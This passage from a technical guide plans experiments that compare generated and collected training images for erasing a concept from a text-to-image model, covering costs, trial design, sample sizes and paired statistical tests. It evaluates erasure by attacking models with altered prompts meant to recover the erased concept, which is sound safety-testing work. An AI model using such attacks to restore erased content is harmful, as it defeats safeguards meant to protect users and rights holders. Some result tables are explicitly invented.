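| Captions | none (the prompts serve) | $133 (one minute each) |
| Clearing rights | none | $667 (five minutes each) |
| Licence fees | none | $1,000 |
| Total | about $53 | about $2,070 |

Clearing and licensing rights accounts for four fifths of the total cost of the collected set. If one illustrator owns all the pictures and licenses them for free, a single agreement that takes four hours would replace the separate clearances and fees, and the total would fall to $560. The developer could also reuse the collected set with later models, but this saves little because remaking the generated set from existing prompts costs only about $13.

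Under these assumptions, even the cheaper collected set costs ten times as much as the generated one. To be worth the extra money, it would have to erase the concept better or do less damage to the model, which a trial can measure.

### A two-by-two trial

The trial uses one model, one target concept and one erasure method, which should be the method the developer plans to use because the result may not hold for others. The method must also train on both target and retain images.

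Changing the source of both kinds of image together would make it impossible to tell which change mattered. A two-by-two design tests all four combinations. These invented results show the share of attacked prompts that still produce the target:

| | Generated retain images | Collected retain images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated target images | 17% | 19% |
| Collected target images | 30% | 40% |

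Switching to collected target images raises the rate by 13 points with generated retain images and by 21 with collected ones, an average of 17. Switching to collected retain images raises it by 2 points with generated target images and by 10 with collected ones, an average of 6. The 8-point difference within each pair is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one source depends on the other. It may arise because some collected retain images show the target, which would partly undo a weak erasure more easily than a strong one.

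A fifth condition uses a mixed target set with generated retain images. The target set should contain 100 pictures from each source to keep the total at 200. The number of pictures alone can make a large difference. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, CLIP recognised related objects in 74.6% of pictures after training on 100 images of guns and 92.1% after 200. If a test compared 100 collected images with 200 generated ones, that effect could easily look like a difference between sources.

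To match the content of the two sets, the developer can caption the collected images and use those captions as prompts for the generated ones, so that both sets cover roughly the same subjects and settings. The same people should check both sets by the same rule, preferably without knowing where each image came from. If either a collected image or the one generated from its caption fails, they should discard both.

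The developer should also save the generated images at the same size and compression as the collected ones, and pass both through the encoder instead of using the generated latents directly. Otherwise the network might respond to traces of compression or encoding unrelated to the concept.

Collected pictures may show subjects the developer wouldn't have thought to request, but close matching removes this practical advantage. The matched trial measures the effect of the source when the content is similar. To compare the sets as a developer would normally make them, a further condition could use pictures generated from prompts written without seeing the collected ones.

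All conditions should have the same batch size, learning rate and number of updates. These settings could still favour one source if the developer chose them using generated images alone, so it is fairer to give each source the same number of tuning runs, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. It also helps to save the model at several points in training, because Kumari and colleagues found that training on real pictures erased Grumpy Cat more slowly. A single early test would have understated the real pictures' effectiveness.

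### Repeating the training

One run per condition isn't enough to separate the effect of the images from random variation between training runs. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 4 points across runs. With five runs in each of two conditions, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends about 5.8 points either side of the estimate. With three runs each, it extends about 9.1 points.

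The two-by-two design uses the runs more efficiently. With five runs in each of the four conditions, ten runs use generated target images and ten use collected ones, which narrows the interval for the average effect of the target source to ±3.8 points. Interactions are harder to detect, so a trial this small would detect only large ones.

Adding test prompts doesn't replace repeating the training runs. If a developer trains one model on each set of images and tests both with 10,000 prompts, the test will measure the difference between those two models precisely, but another pair trained the same way might differ in the opposite direction.

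The five conditions would need 25 training runs, which would take about 22 hours at TICoE's speed of 52 minutes a run. Testing each model on 1,900 prompts (200 for the target, 700 for related concepts and 1,000 everyday captions) would produce 47,500 pictures and take another 13 hours. Attacks could take the longest, at about 42 hours if each model is tested with 100 prompts and altering each prompt takes a minute. The total is 77 hours, or $77 at the assumed price, which is far less than the cost of clearing rights for 200 pictures.

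### How many test prompts

The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two success rates. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the error level and the power. For 17% and 34%, the rates in the Co-Erasing comparison after rounding, the calculation is

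$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.1411+0.2244)}{0.17^2}\approx 100$$

The same formula gives the other sample sizes in this table:

| Difference to detect | Prompts per condition |
| --- | --- |
| 17% against 34% | about 100 |
| 10% against 20% | about 200 |
| 5% against 10% | about 430 |
| 1% against 3% | about 765 |
| 90% against 85% of related concepts kept | about 685 |

The formula is an approximation, and a more cautious version that corrects for small counts raises 100 to about 110 and 765 to about 860. A test with only 50 prompts could reliably distinguish a 2% success rate only from a rate of about 18% or more. The gun results in *Beyond Text Prompts* apparently used 50 prompts. The paper's three runs on different versions of Stable Diffusion had success rates of 10%, 2% and 4% under the UDA attack. With 50 prompts per run, those rates would mean five, one and two successes, and chance could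 explain the differences.

Repeated pictures from one prompt don't count as separate prompts. *SPEED* generates ten pictures from each of 80 templates, or 800 per character. If $m$ is the number of pictures per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the sample is worth only

$$\frac{800}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. With $m=10$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, that is 216.

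Human ratings have the same limitation. To check its erasure of three cartoon characters, *SPEED* had 30 people judge 50 pictures, apparently for each character and method. The resulting 1,500 votes per set are plenty to establish what those pictures show, but the evidence about the model still comes from only 50 pictures.

### Why the same prompts should go to every model

Some prompts produce the target with almost any model, and others almost never do. If two models receive different prompts, one may do worse because its prompts were more likely to produce the target. Giving both models the same prompts and starting noises removes that difference. An attack will alter the prompts differently for each model, but the developer can still pair the results by the original prompt.

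Suppose two models receive the same 100 prompts. Both produce the target for 15, only the model trained on collected images does for 19, only the one trained on generated images does for 2, and neither does for 64. The success rates are 34% for the model trained on collected images and 17% for the other. The 79 prompts on which the models agree don't help determine which is better, so the test uses the other 21. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 4,500 trials. A test that treated the same results as two unrelated samples would put the chance of a gap this large at about one in 170.

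Pairing can therefore reduce the number of prompts needed. With this much agreement between the models, a test would need about 55 prompts instead of 100 to detect the difference between 17% and 34%. For the difference between 1% and 3%, the number would fall from about 765 to 470 if four fifths of the first model's failures also occurred in the second. If the models' results were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number.

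The developer should also test every model on unused prompts and pictures from both sources, and report the results for each source separately, because an average could hide a model's failure on one of them.

The developer should also choose the main comparison before looking at any results, because five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real differences.

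### What to do with the results

The test may miss a real difference between the two sources, so the width of the confidence interval matters as much as the estimate. If the two models each score 17% on 100 separate prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 10 points either way, so one source could still be much better.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next action |
| --- | --- | --- |
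| Generated target images erase better on tests from both sources | The collected pictures differ from what the model draws, or their captions fit poorly | Check a sample of the collected pictures and captions, then repeat once with the problems fixed |
| Collected target images erase better on tests from both sources | The generated pictures show the concept poorly or miss some of its forms | Improve the prompts and filtering, generate a new set and test it against the collected one |
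| Each model passes tests from its own source and fails the others | Both training sets have gaps | Look at the mixed condition, and add pictures of the forms that still appear |
| The mixed set does better than either source alone | The two sources cover different forms of the concept | Try other proportions with the total number of pictures unchanged |
| The target source matters only with one kind of retain image | Some retain images may show the target | Run a detector over the retain set, remove what it finds and retrain |
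| Erasure succeeds, but related concepts suffer in every condition | The retain sets lack close neighbours, or the erasure is too strong | Add those neighbours, or stop training earlier |
| Repeated runs differ more than the sources do | Training is unstable | Lower the learning rate or add runs before comparing sources |
| No clear difference, with a wide interval | The trial is too small | Add prompts if the results vary mostly between prompts, or runs if they vary mostly between runs |
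| No difference large enough to matter, with a narrow interval | The source has little effect for this concept and method | Use the cheaper set |
| Every condition fails under attack | The method, or the choice of weights to train, is probably at fault | Change the method before spending more on images |
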